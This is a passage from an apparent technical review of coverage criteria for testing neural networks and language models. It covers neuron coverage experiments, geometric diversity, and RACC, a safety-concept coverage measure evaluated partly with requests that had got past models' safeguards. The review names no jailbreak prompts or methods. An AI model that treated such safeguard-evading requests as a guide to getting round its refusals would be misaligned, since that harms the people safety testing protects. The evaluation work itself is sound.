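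The classification experiments started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. Three attack programs then edited the texts until the model misclassified them. One program changes characters, one replaces words and one does both. Adding the misclassified texts to the originals raised coverage on almost every criterion except NLC. BERT's strong-activation coverage, for instance, rose from 49.9% to between 65.9% and 70.4%, depending on the attack.

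Chance, rather than a response to errors, could explain this large increase. If each unit's normal range had come from roughly 5,000 texts, adding 5,000 ordinary texts would also have raised the score to about 67%.

To separate the effect of errors from that of novelty, Ren and colleagues made another 5,000 texts with similar edits that did not change the model's answer. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a pair of questions left the answer the same, whereas "medicwne" changed it. The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the coverage of the original 5,000 texts.

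| Criterion | Decoders: noise | Decoders: errors | Encoders: noise | Encoders: errors | T5: noise | T5: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 bins | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

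Harmless edits produced nearly all of the increase of almost five points. Ren and colleagues put the average extra coverage from errors at 0.32 points in their abstract and 0.28 in their results. The figures in their table average 0.23 points over all 33 comparisons, or 0.27 without NLC and NLC+, which are not measured in percentages.

The difference is probably real, though tiny. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five random subsamples and tested 26 of the 33 results for significance, leaving out those where coverage had no room to rise. In 16 of the 26, errors raised coverage significantly more than noise did. The biggest gap was for neuron coverage in the decoder models, where errors added more than twice as much coverage as noise. That gap was still only 2.2 points, even though half of the inputs in the suite were errors.

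Even this small effect may not come from the errors themselves. An attack program keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, so the erroneous texts may contain more edits than the harmless ones. Matching the two sets by the number of changed characters and words would show how much of the gap remains.

An edit that leaves the model's answer unchanged can still produce a useful test. Kim and colleagues argue that such edits can push an input closer to the point where the model's prediction would change, making it more likely to expose a fault in a later version. They created 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier and compared the ordinary test images with copies that an attack had altered without changing the prediction. The altered images exposed 46 of the faulty models and the ordinary images 44. That difference is too small to show that altered images are better,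 but they did no worse. A criterion that rewards harmless edits can therefore still be rewarding useful tests. Ren and colleagues' noise was random, however, so it was less likely than an attack to push inputs near such a point.

Kim and colleagues also question whether anyone should expect coverage to track errors. In ordinary software, a single test that reveals a fault usually has much lower coverage than a large suite of normal cases that all pass. A suite of only unusual inputs could reveal many faults and still leave most of the system's normal behaviour untested. On this view, coverage measures how widely a suite tests a model, and it can do that well even if it correlates weakly with errors. The weak correlation does make coverage a poor way to choose the tests most likely to fail.

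### Ranking suites by variety

If coverage measures how widely a suite explores a model, it should at least be higher for varied suites than for repetitive ones. Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing the original 5,000 texts with two sets of near copies. They built the first set by making small random edits to 100 of the texts until they had 5,000 again (though their formula gives the starting subset as 10% of the original, or 500 texts). They built the second set in the same way but made it several times larger. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts, then the larger set of near copies, then the smaller one. The strong-activation scores on the classification tasks followed this order for all three models.

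| Model | 5,000 separate texts | Larger set of near copies | 5,000 near copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45.1% | 36.4% | 26.5% |
| BERT | 49.8% | 42.5% | 32.4% |
| T5 | 49.8% | 33.7% | 26.4% |

The comparison between the first two columns matters most because the suite with fewer texts has the higher score, so suite size cannot explain the result. The comparison between the two sets of near copies is much less informative, because coverage almost always rises when a tester adds more inputs of the same kind.

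Including translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues report that the scores followed the expected order in 44 of 56 cases. Their tables list only 55 cases, and one of the 44 is a mistake, because T5's NLC+ score was 0.479 for the original texts and 0.481 for the larger set of near copies. The correct count is therefore 43 of 55. Most of the failures came from NLC and NLC+, which followed the order in only 3 of 10 cases, and from NC with a low threshold, which was often so close to its maximum that the suites had nearly equal scores. The other criteria and settings followed the order much more often.

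This result is more encouraging than those for image models, where Usman and colleagues concluded that many coverage criteria were insensitive to differences in what a suite tests and to how well it finds defects. It also fits the original reason for applying coverage to CheckList, which was to detect near copies.

Ren and colleagues took their design from Yuan and colleagues, who had compared 10,000 test images with copies of 100 images to which they added random noise. However, Kim and colleagues object to deciding in advance which suite is more varied and then grading criteria on whether they score that suite higher. They point out that variety has no single definition. A tester could compare images by their pixels, their meaning or the activations they produce, and the results can differ. For example, two images that look identical to a person may have very different effects inside a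 network. Varied suites can also have low coverage if they consist mostly of unusual cases.

Kim and colleagues supported this with an experiment on small colour images. They summarised each suite by its average activation pattern and measured the distance between each set of noisy copies and the full test set, with zero meaning identical patterns. The distance was 0.00006 when the copies came from 100 randomly chosen images and 0.011, about 190 times larger, when they came from 100 similar images. By this measure, images chosen at random, as Yuan and colleagues' were, kept most of the full set's variety.

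The experiment shows that the presumed ranking depends on the definition of variety, but the ranking is still reasonable for some purposes. A suite can match the average activations of the full test set while repeating the same 100 images. A tester who wants to remove near copies would still want a criterion that gave this suite a lower score.

The objection is stronger against a broader reading of Ren and colleagues' results. One of their test suites has 5,000 separate texts and another has 100 texts with dozens of edits each, a difference a tester could see by reading a few pages. Success on this comparison does not show that coverage can rank two realistic suites, such as 40 templates with many words each and 100 templates with few.

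Kim and colleagues recommend building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests in the previous one, and measuring how much a criterion's score rises with each addition. The larger suite then covers at least as much as the smaller one by any definition of coverage. They also suggest planting known faults in a model and checking which criteria give higher scores to the suites that expose them.

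Ren and colleagues' third experiment tested class balance by comparing coverage for 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0% for the smallest suite, 67.5% for 5,000 texts from one class and 83.0% for 5,000 texts from two. The last two suites are the same size, so the second class must account for the difference between them.

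These results are not fully independent of those on near copies. In 29 of the 33 cases, the two-class suite has the same score, to three decimal places, as the original 5,000 texts in the earlier experiment. The two experiments therefore seem to compare largely the same varied suite with different repetitive ones.

Class balance is also easy to check without coverage, since counting the model's predicted labels would reveal a suite with only one class. Coverage would be more useful if it could detect missing kinds of input within a class, such as negative reviews that contain no negative words, but the experiment did not test that.

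### Searching for errors with coverage

In the fourth experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for errors. A program started with 1,000 texts in a queue and made small changes to them, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changing the tense or repeating something. If a change altered the model's answer, the program saved the new text as an error. If the answer stayed the same but coverage rose, it added the new text to the queue. It discarded the rest and stopped after generating 10,000 texts. The comparison program made random changes without measuring coverage.

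Translation and summarisation have no single right label, so Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score based on how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. The times in the table are for classification.

| Guidance | Errors per 10,000 texts | Fall in BLEU | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | 7.11% | Not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 7.56% | 97 |
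| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 7.94% | 115 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 7.61% | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 10.65% | 265 |

NC alone found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three criteria together found 456 more, an increase of 29%. This is the study's best evidence that coverage can help a tester find errors, although the effect in the noise experiment was tiny. Ren and colleagues explain that a weak signal can build up over many rounds, because the program keeps developing texts that produce new activity and drops those that don't.

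Another explanation is that the guided program edits some texts more often. It returns altered texts to the queue, so a text can collect several changes, whereas the random program appears to have changed only the original texts. More changes make a different answer more likely, regardless of coverage. Using three criteria would strengthen this effect, because a text returns to the queue if coverage rises on any one of them. A fairer comparison program would return randomly chosen altered texts to the queue at the same rate.

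Repeated changes can also alter a text's meaning, as in the metamorphic tests that failed because of the edit rather than the model. After two synonym substitutions and a change of tense, the original label for "The plot was fine" may no longer be correct. If the guided texts contain more changes, they probably also produce more of these false alarms, so some of the 456 extra errors may not be model errors.

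At the random program's success rate, a tester would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 errors, which is 2,870 more than the guided program generated. Guidance saves time only if generating and testing those extra texts would take longer than measuring coverage. Ren and colleagues give no time for the random program, so it is unclear whether guidance saves time. For a small classifier such as BERT, generating more random texts could well be quicker. For translation and summarisation, the search with all three criteria took over two hours. Ren and colleagues advise weighing the time required against the benefit.

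### Older models and artificial mistakes

Ren and colleagues found little difference between small and large models. On the classification tasks, the near-copy experiment gave the expected order in 8 of 11 measurements for BERT and 9 of 11 for the far larger Llama. In the class-balance experiment, the counts were 9 for BERT and 10 for Llama. BERT's counts were slightly lower because its coverage was already close to 100%.

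This gives some reason to expect similar results from other models in that range, but BERT and Llama also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Llama, the newest of the six models, was first released in 2023, and the others date from 2018 and 2019. Only the companies that run closed models such as GPT-5 could repeat the experiments on them.

People also use language models differently now. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one task and cut most texts to 128 tokens. A chat assistant uses the same weights for many tasks, follows instructions in a prompt and may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so averaging over all of them could hide a neuron's brief response. Ren and colleagues also note that their experiments did not cover prompt injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions in a text to take control of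 a model.

A more basic limitation is that all of the study's errors on classification tasks came from programs that misspelled or replaced words until the model failed. Newer models such as GPT-5 handled ordinary misspellings better in the FLUKE tests, although deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than random typos.

Kim and colleagues also complain that coverage research in general has concentrated on adversarial examples and paid little attention to inputs that a model gets wrong without being attacked. CheckList was designed to find such errors. For example, BERT misreads "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which contains no adversarial misspelling and may produce ordinary activations. Researchers could test whether coverage responds to these mistakes by comparing sentences that a model gets wrong with sentences from the same templates that it gets right. Ren and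 colleagues did not make this comparison, since they started only from texts that the models had classified correctly.

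## Measuring variety by input text or by internal concepts

Neuron coverage rises with almost any new activity in a network, and in Ren and colleagues' experiments harmless edits raised it nearly as much as errors did. One alternative is to measure how varied the test inputs are, which works even when a model's internals are private. Another is to count only the internal activity that represents chosen concepts, such as deception or violence.

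### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted a measure that needs neither the tested model nor its answers. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, they ran each test image through VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network, and used its activations as a list of features describing the picture. Writing one image's features in each row gives a table V. Multiplying V by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives a matrix of similarities between every pair of images. Geometric diversity is the determinant of that matrix:

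G = det(V Vᵀ)

For two inputs a and b, this equals (a·a)(b·b) − (a·b)². Suppose each input has two features, with A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.2) and C = (0.1, 0.9).

| Pair | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.82 × 0.68 − 0.74² | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.82 × 0.82 − 0.18² | 0.64 |

The result is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two feature lists span, or a squared volume for more than two inputs. The feature lists of near copies such as A and B point in almost the same direction, so they span very little area.

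A alone scores 0.82, so adding B lowers the score. Kim and colleagues expect a coverage criterion never to fall when inputs are added. Geometric diversity can fall, so testers should only use it to compare sets of the same size. It is also zero for any set that contains duplicates or has more inputs than features.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also included geometric diversity in the experiment that found coverage rarely tracked faults. A network has no faulty line of code, so they grouped the misclassified images by their VGG-16 features and by their right and wrong labels, and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images right, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The errors within a group therefore seem to share a cause.

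They then drew 60 random test sets for each of 30 settings (combinations of network, dataset and set size). The table shows how often each measure had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, two versions | 3 and 0 |
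| NC, boundary and strong-activation coverage | 2 each |

The coverage criteria had 18 such results in 210. Chance would produce about five, so coverage may be weakly related to faults. Geometric diversity was far more consistent, although its correlations were modest, ranging from 0.26 to 0.37 for one of the digit networks.

These results concern the number of different faults. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of images that the network misclassified. A more varied set therefore seems to contain about as many failures as any other, but these failures have more distinct causes.

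Part of the advantage could come from how the researchers counted faults. They used the same VGG-16 features to calculate diversity and to group the misclassified images, so a set more spread out in those features may land in more groups simply because of this overlap. To check, they grouped all the test images, right and wrong, and found that sets reaching more of these groups did not reveal more faults. This is reassuring, but if the full test set forms only a few large groups, nearly every sample would reach most of them and the check could not detect much. Counting faults with features from a different network would be a stronger test.

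Geometric diversity also had a significant positive correlation with coverage in only 13 of 175 settings. But in Ren and colleagues' text experiments, most coverage criteria clearly separated varied suites from near copies. The results may differ because random sets of the same size vary much less than the suites Ren and colleagues built.

*DeepGD* (2023), a follow-up from the same team, describes a method for choosing test images. The images it chose were more varied than those chosen by other black-box methods at every selection size, though the team measured variety by geometric diversity itself.

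All of these experiments used images, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues left text for later work. The calculation is easy to apply to text because a sentence-embedding model, like the one LLMORPH uses to compare answers, can supply the features. If every vector has length 1, two sentences with cosine similarity c have a diversity of 1 − c². An embedding model might give "The food is poor" and "The food is not poor" a similarity of 0.95, for a diversity of 0.10. An unrelated pair with a similarity of 0.2 would have a diversity of 0.96. A tester selecting for diversity would tend to drop one of the first pair, although a negation test may depend on comparing them.

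### Covering combinations of input features

A diversity score gives testers no target at which to stop. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, instead calculate coverage as a percentage. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. They train it on the same data as the model under test, so the tester needs that data but not the model's internals.

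They illustrate the idea with black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. Each picture has 4,096 pixels, but the autoencoder encodes it as six numbers. Five of these appear to control horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth doesn't vary with the input, so the method drops it.

The tester divides the range of each remaining number into intervals and checks which combinations of intervals occur in the tests. Ten features with five intervals each have about 9.8 million full combinations (5¹⁰), which is too many to cover, so the tester checks pairs of features instead. There are 45 pairs with 25 combinations of intervals each, or 1,125 in total, and a single test covers 45 of them. Coverage is the share of these 1,125 combinations that appear in at least one test. A tester who wants a stricter standard can use triples.

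Some combinations rarely occur in realistic data, so Dola and colleagues leave them out of the total. The tester sets how much of the realistic range to include, such as 95% for an ordinary system or 99.999% for a critical one. Dola and colleagues also discard test inputs that look too different from the training data. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that white-box criteria count such inputs, which can inflate their scores.

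Dola and colleagues report that their measure tends to be higher for test suites with more fault-revealing inputs, and that it is more sensitive to differences between suites than neuron-based criteria are. In a follow-up, *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of compressed representation to generate new tests, including rare ones.

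The filter could remove useful cases from behavioural tests of language. If a sentiment model was fine-tuned on SST-2, which consists of film reviews, a filter based on those reviews might discard CheckList's tweets to airlines and misspellings such as "thakns". Testers write such cases largely to find out how a model handles text unlike its training data.

### From neurons to directions

Measures based only on inputs cannot show whether two different sentences have the same effect on the model. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) measures coverage inside the network, using hidden features extracted from its layers instead of neurons. A test suite scores well if it produces a wide range of values for each feature and exercises the dependencies between features.

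Researchers first measured coverage in large language models by neuron activity. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit Zhou and colleagues (2024) with the first study to apply existing coverage criteria to safety tests of these models, which check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues could adapt only five neuron-level criteria, including NC, top-k coverage and NLC. LeCov, the set of criteria that gave mixed results for selecting tests, also relies on neuron-level activity and was designed for testing truthfulness.

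Wei and colleagues consider KMNC and the boundary criteria impractical because the tester would have to run the full training data through the model to find each neuron's range. The training data for a general chat model is enormous and often private, but the training set for a model fine-tuned on a single task is much smaller. Ren and colleagues measured these criteria on Llama only after fine-tuning it for single tasks.

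Wei and colleagues also object that most of a model's activity is unrelated to safety. Their method, RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria), therefore identifies a few directions related to safety and measures coverage only along those.

### RACC step by step

The tester starts with a calibration set, by default 100 harmful requests spread evenly over the categories of a safety benchmark. For each request x, the tester records the model's hidden state h(x), the vector of activations at a chosen layer. Wei and colleagues use four middle layers and average the final scores.

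Next, the tester subtracts the average hidden state μ from each vector and applies principal component analysis. This finds the direction in which the 100 vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on. RACC keeps the first 64 directions and treats each as a concept. For any new prompt x, the strength of concept j is the projection of the prompt's hidden state onto direction vⱼ:

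fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the average is μ = (1, 2), and the two directions are v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). A prompt with the hidden state (6, 7) differs from the average by (5, 5). Its strengths are f₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and f₂ = −4 + 3 = −1. With a threshold of 5, the prompt covers the first concept but not the second.

Six criteria turn these strengths into scores. Three look at concepts individually and three at how they combine.

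| Criterion | What it counts | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Concepts that at least one prompt activates above a threshold | 5.0 |
| Top-k feature coverage | Concepts that rank among the k strongest for at least one prompt | k = 2 |
| Feature intensity coverage | Intensity bins reached, over all concepts | 10 bins per concept |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters, formed from the calibration set, that test prompts fall into | 32 clusters |
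| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of concepts that a single prompt activates together | 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one test prompt far from the centre | Distance of 8.0 |

The individual criteria are versions of NC, top-k neuron coverage and KMNC, with concepts in place of neurons. Each score is a share of the possible total, which for pairs drawn from 64 concepts, for example, is 2,016.

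Wei and colleagues looked at the prompts with the highest strengths on five of the ten leading directions and found recognisable themes, including deception, harassment at work and weapons. Most of the 64 directions remain unexplained. Principal components capture how the calibration requests differ, which could include length and phrasing as well as subject. In one suite, the prompt that raised pairwise coverage most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers, which activated 276 pairs of concepts.

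The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. A prompt with a strength of −8 does not pass a threshold of 5 under the printed formula, but it would pass if the software returned the same direction reversed. Using absolute values would avoid this, and Wei and colleagues use them when they set thresholds automatically.

### How RACC responds to different prompts

To test RACC, Wei and colleagues added prompts of one of four kinds, in equal numbers, to a suite of harmful requests. They used two safety benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. The table shows the average percentage change in the six RACC criteria and in the five neuron criteria.

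| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8 | +8.8 | +11.0 | +7.9 |
| Rewordings | +1.7 | +7.8 | +6.7 | +21.7 |
| Harmless instructions | +0.8 | +21.6 | +2.7 | +43.3 |
| Requests that had got past the model's safeguards | +7.7 | +9.6 | +17.9 | +12.9 |

Adding harmless instructions to the suite barely raised RACC, but raised the neuron average more than any other addition. Replacing part of the suite with harmless instructions, while keeping its size the same, lowered RACC by 4.9% on SorryBench and 9.6% on ORBench, and raised the neuron average by 16.8% and 30.4% respectively.

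The neuron criteria are not necessarily wrong here, because everyday instructions on new subjects do produce new activity, and a tester checking a model's general behaviour would want a measure to reflect that. RACC is better suited to the narrower task of measuring how well a suite covers harmful requests.

The neuron average also combines measures on very different scales. NC was already close to 100% and rose by less than 1% when the researchers added harmless instructions. The number of distinct patterns of top-ranked neurons started at only about five on ORBench and rose by 84%.

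Wei and colleagues wanted RACC to be insensitive to rewordings, but they only partly succeeded. On ORBench, rewordings raised RACC by more than 60% of the amount that entirely new requests did.

The higher scores for requests that had got past the safeguards are less reliable than they appear in the table. In a further experiment on Vicuna, the researchers tried three settings for each criterion. According to their tables, the successful requests raised the individual criteria less than ordinary harmful requests did in 15 of 18 comparisons, and less in 29 of 36 comparisons across all six criteria. The researchers nevertheless write that the successful requests consistently raised the individual criteria more than other additions did.

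RACC's most convincing result comes from suites of equal size. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 harmful requests that covered two, five or ten categories of risk. RACC was 21% higher for five categories than for two, and 52% higher for ten, while the neuron average fell by 4% and rose by 1% respectively. The benchmark already labels each request with its category, so a tester using it could count the labels instead. RACC would be more useful for unlabelled prompts.

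Wei and colleagues also used RACC to sort a pool of prompts in which half were useful and half were rewordings or harmless instructions. In the top half of the ranking, 70% of the prompts were useful on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench. A random order would give 50% on average. Ranking by neuron coverage gave only 25% and 38%, because it placed the rewordings and harmless instructions higher. A classifier that detects harmful requests could also remove the harmless instructions, but the researchers did not compare RACC with one.

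### The calibration set decides what counts

RACC can only measure coverage of concepts that its calibration set brings out. To test the effect of this limit, Wei and colleagues divided ten categories of risk into five pairs and calibrated on one pair at a time. They scored suites of 100 requests, with each suite drawn from two categories. Compared with suites whose categories both matched the calibration set, suites with one match scored 10% lower on average, and suites with no match scored 25% lower.

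A tester comparing these scores would conclude that the last suite covered less, although it had as many requests and categories. The drop is also fairly small for a complete mismatch, so the directions must capture a good deal that harmful requests have in common. A high score therefore does not prove that a suite covers the particular risks in the calibration set.

The calibration set also needs enough examples. With only 10 requests, Vicuna's RACC score rose slightly more for rewordings than for requests that got past its safeguards. Once their average is subtracted, ten vectors can define at most nine directions, far fewer than the 64 RACC normally uses. Results improved with 20 requests and were clearer with 100.

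To apply the method to a CheckList suite, a tester would first have to collect sentences that require skills such as handling negation and changes over time. If nobody thought to include sentences such as "I used to hate this airline", the directions might not reflect that construction, and a suite without such sentences could still get a high score. CheckList's users face the same problem when a capability is missing from their list.

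### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Qwen-Scope used to detect redundant benchmarks, can find candidate concepts without the tester having to list them first. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. They explain that because language models learn many concepts, an autoencoder must be very large to recover all the relevant features.

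If F is the set of features that matter for the task, coverage is the share of features in F that at least one test activates. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses this kind of coverage to create varied synthetic data.

*Less is Enough* compares this approach with grouping ordinary activations into clusters. Several features can belong to one cluster, so an input can fall in the cluster without activating all of them. The paper proves that counting the autoencoder's features avoids this problem. However, the proof follows directly from defining coverage as a count of those features, so it is not evidence that they are the right things to count.

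Testers have to choose F because coverage of all the features would be tiny. Suppose 32 of 16 million features are active for each token. A suite of 1,500 ten-token sentences could then activate at most 480,000 features, or 3%. Restricting F to features related to negation or sentiment would give a more useful percentage, but someone has to decide which features those are.

According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an autoencoder recovers a concept less reliably if the concept is absent or extremely rare in its training data. Differences between languages and scripts add further imbalances. For instance, an autoencoder trained mainly on English might have no feature for a Tagalog slur, and the coverage score would not show the gap.

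Even so, these features could help testers find behaviours they had not considered. A tester could run a large sample of real user messages through the model and list the features that the messages activate but the test suite does not. Someone would then have to read the messages behind each feature, decide whether the difference matters and write tests with the correct expected answers.

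## The argument for combining the two, premise by premise

Even if coverage is a poor guide to errors in general, it might still help a tester shorten a list of 1,500 templated sentences. Sekhon and colleagues hope that requiring test cases to differ in how the model processes them, as well as in their wording, could reduce the number needed without making testing worse at detecting errors. Their reasoning needs four premises.

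1. Behavioural suites contain cases that look different but exercise the same computation.
2. Coverage detects this sameness.
3. Cases that exercise new computation are likelier to reveal new faults.
4. The gain repays the cost and the access that coverage requires.

### Different sentences, same computation

The cinema program runs exactly the same lines for ages 30 and 40, so "the same computation" has a plain meaning there. In a network, two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so whether their computations count as the same depends on how wide the bins are. With Sekhon and colleagues' ten bins per unit, 71% of edited sentences reached at least one new bin. A critic can therefore say that the first premise is literally false, and that a tester can make it true of any two sentences by choosing wide enough bins.

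The best reply is that testers need to know which results they could have predicted from other results, and this doesn't require identical activations. Templated suites contain many such predictable results. One BERT model got every HateCheck case right for one reclaimed slur and every case wrong for three others, so a few cases per slur would have revealed the pattern.

This weaker version of the premise is well supported, but it gives testers less reason to look inside the model. In Sekhon and colleagues' four-sentence example, someone reading only the text would probably drop the same two sentences as the filter. Coverage adds something only when sentences that look alike produce different activations, or sentences that look unrelated produce similar ones. For example, a model might process "The food is poor" and "The food is not poor" very differently, although they share almost every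 word. Sekhon and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

### Does coverage notice the repetition?

Ren and colleagues found that most coverage criteria gave lower scores to near copies than to the same number of separate texts, which supports the second premise for whole suites. Filtering is harder because it evaluates one case at a time. A harmless misspelling can reach new bins, so the filter keeps a redundant case. Adding "not" to a long sentence may barely change a unit's average, so the filter can also discard a useful test.

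A rough filter could still save work if it made fewer of these mistakes than dropping cases at random would. Researchers could check this by matching each dropped case with the kept case whose activations are most similar, then counting how often the model passes both or fails both. If a model fails 10% of cases, the baseline is 82%, because two cases picked at random agree that often (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 85% would be poor evidence that the filter drops redundant cases, while 98% would be good evidence. Repeating the check with cases matched by wording instead would show whether the activations add anything.

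### The debate over code coverage

The third premise has a counterpart in ordinary software, where engineers have long disagreed about whether test suites with higher code coverage find more faults. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) summarises twelve earlier studies. Eight found some link between coverage and fault detection independent of suite size, but its strength varied between them.

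Inozemtseva and Holmes then ran a larger experiment with five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from the tests each program's developers had written, with 1,000 suites at each size, starting at three tests. They measured effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault. A suite's score is the share of these copies it detects.

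When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, the rank correlation between statement coverage and this score ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from 0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. Much of the apparent benefit of coverage arose because larger suites tend to cover more code and also find more faults. Stricter coverage criteria did no better than statement coverage. They advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but not as a target for quality.

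Another 2014 study, by Rahul Gopinath and others, covered 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between statement coverage and the detection of planted faults. Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve the correlation. This seemed to contradict Inozemtseva and Holmes's result, but the two teams asked different questions. Gopinath's team compared complete suites across projects, while Inozemtseva and Holmes compared random samples within each project.

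Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on the contradiction. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested image models, argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that suite size is not a confounder (an outside factor that drives both coverage and fault detection). Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and suite size is a result of those choices rather than a target. If aiming for coverage leads a developer to write more tests, and those tests find more faults, then holding size fixed removes part of the benefit that researchers want to measure.

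They also identify a statistical trap in studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular fault. If K of the N available tests reveal the fault, a random suite of n tests detects it with probability:

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

One real fault is revealed by 23 of 6,068 tests, and a random suite containing 10% of the tests detects it 91% of the time. When nearly every suite detects the fault, the correlation between detection and any smoothly varying score has a low maximum, here about 0.56. A reader unaware of this limit would call 0.56 moderate, even if the underlying relationship were as close as it could be. The limit does not apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they scored each suite on thousands of faults at once.

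The same formula shows where coverage could help with a CheckList suite. If one weakness makes a model fail 150 of 1,500 cases, a random subset of 50 will include at least one failing case 99.5% of the time, so no selection method can do much better. If a weakness affects only five cases, a random subset of 50 will miss it 84% of the time, and only experiments with rare faults like this can show whether coverage is better than random selection.

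Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison on 231 real faults from Java programs. To build each suite, they went through the tests in random order, kept each one that covered something new, and stopped when nothing was left to cover. This is essentially Sekhon and colleagues' filter with a threshold of zero. They repeated the procedure 100 times per fault and compared each suite with random suites of the same size. The CheckList filtering experiment lacks this comparison.

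On average, tests chosen by coverage detected more faults than the same number chosen at random, but suites reduced by coverage lost a substantial part of the full suites' ability to detect faults. Suites reduced by mutation testing, which keeps tests that detect additional planted faults, kept most of that ability but were larger. So even for ordinary code, where the case for coverage is strongest, a coverage filter does better than random selection but still discards tests that would detect faults. This counts against the hope that filtering could save work without missing errors.

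### How far the analogy with neurons goes

Chen and colleagues suggest a measure that makes the third premise more precise. Probabilistic coupling is the share of tests satisfying a coverage goal that also reveal a given fault. In the cinema program with the wrong multiplication sign, every test that runs line 4 reveals the fault, so the coupling is 1. If the programmer instead writes `age > 65`, only a customer aged exactly 65 reveals the fault. Suppose the goal is to make the condition false, and there is one test for each age from 0 to 65. All 66 tests meet the goal but only one fails, so the coupling is about 0.015 and meeting the goal gives the tester almost no help in finding the fault.

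For a network, the goal would be to reach a particular activation bin, and the coupling would be the share of cases reaching it that fail for a particular reason. Researchers could calculate this for a templated suite, where the slots often identify the reason. They would need to check the result on new cases, because a bin that only one case reaches has a coupling of either 0 or 1. Among millions of bins, many would seem to predict a fault perfectly by chance.

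The analogy with code holds in some respects. Larger suites tend to reach more bins and reveal more faults, so researchers need to compare suites of equal size when testing networks too. Some activity patterns also arise only for certain inputs, and a suite without those inputs provides no evidence about how the model handles them.

The analogy with code coverage fails because a line of code that never runs can't affect the output, but a unit below its threshold still can. A model's mistake also may not be confined to one part that some inputs avoid, since every sentence passes through most of the same weights. Neuron coverage is also harder to act on. If no test ran a line that handles older customers, a programmer can read the line and see that the suite needs an older customer. A tester who learns that no test has reached the seventh bin of unit 412 still doesn't know what sentence to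 write. This undermines even the use of coverage that Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend, which is finding under-tested parts of a program, although covering recognisable concepts, as RACC does, could partly restore it.

The direct evidence on language models is weak too. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, errors raised coverage only slightly more than harmless edits did. Coverage-guided search produced more misclassified texts than random changes, but many of the extra texts could expose the same fault.

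### What access coverage requires

Users of a closed model usually see only its outputs, so they cannot measure coverage. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a general case for giving outside auditors more access. They define black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations. White-box access also includes the weights, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and the ability to fine-tune the model.

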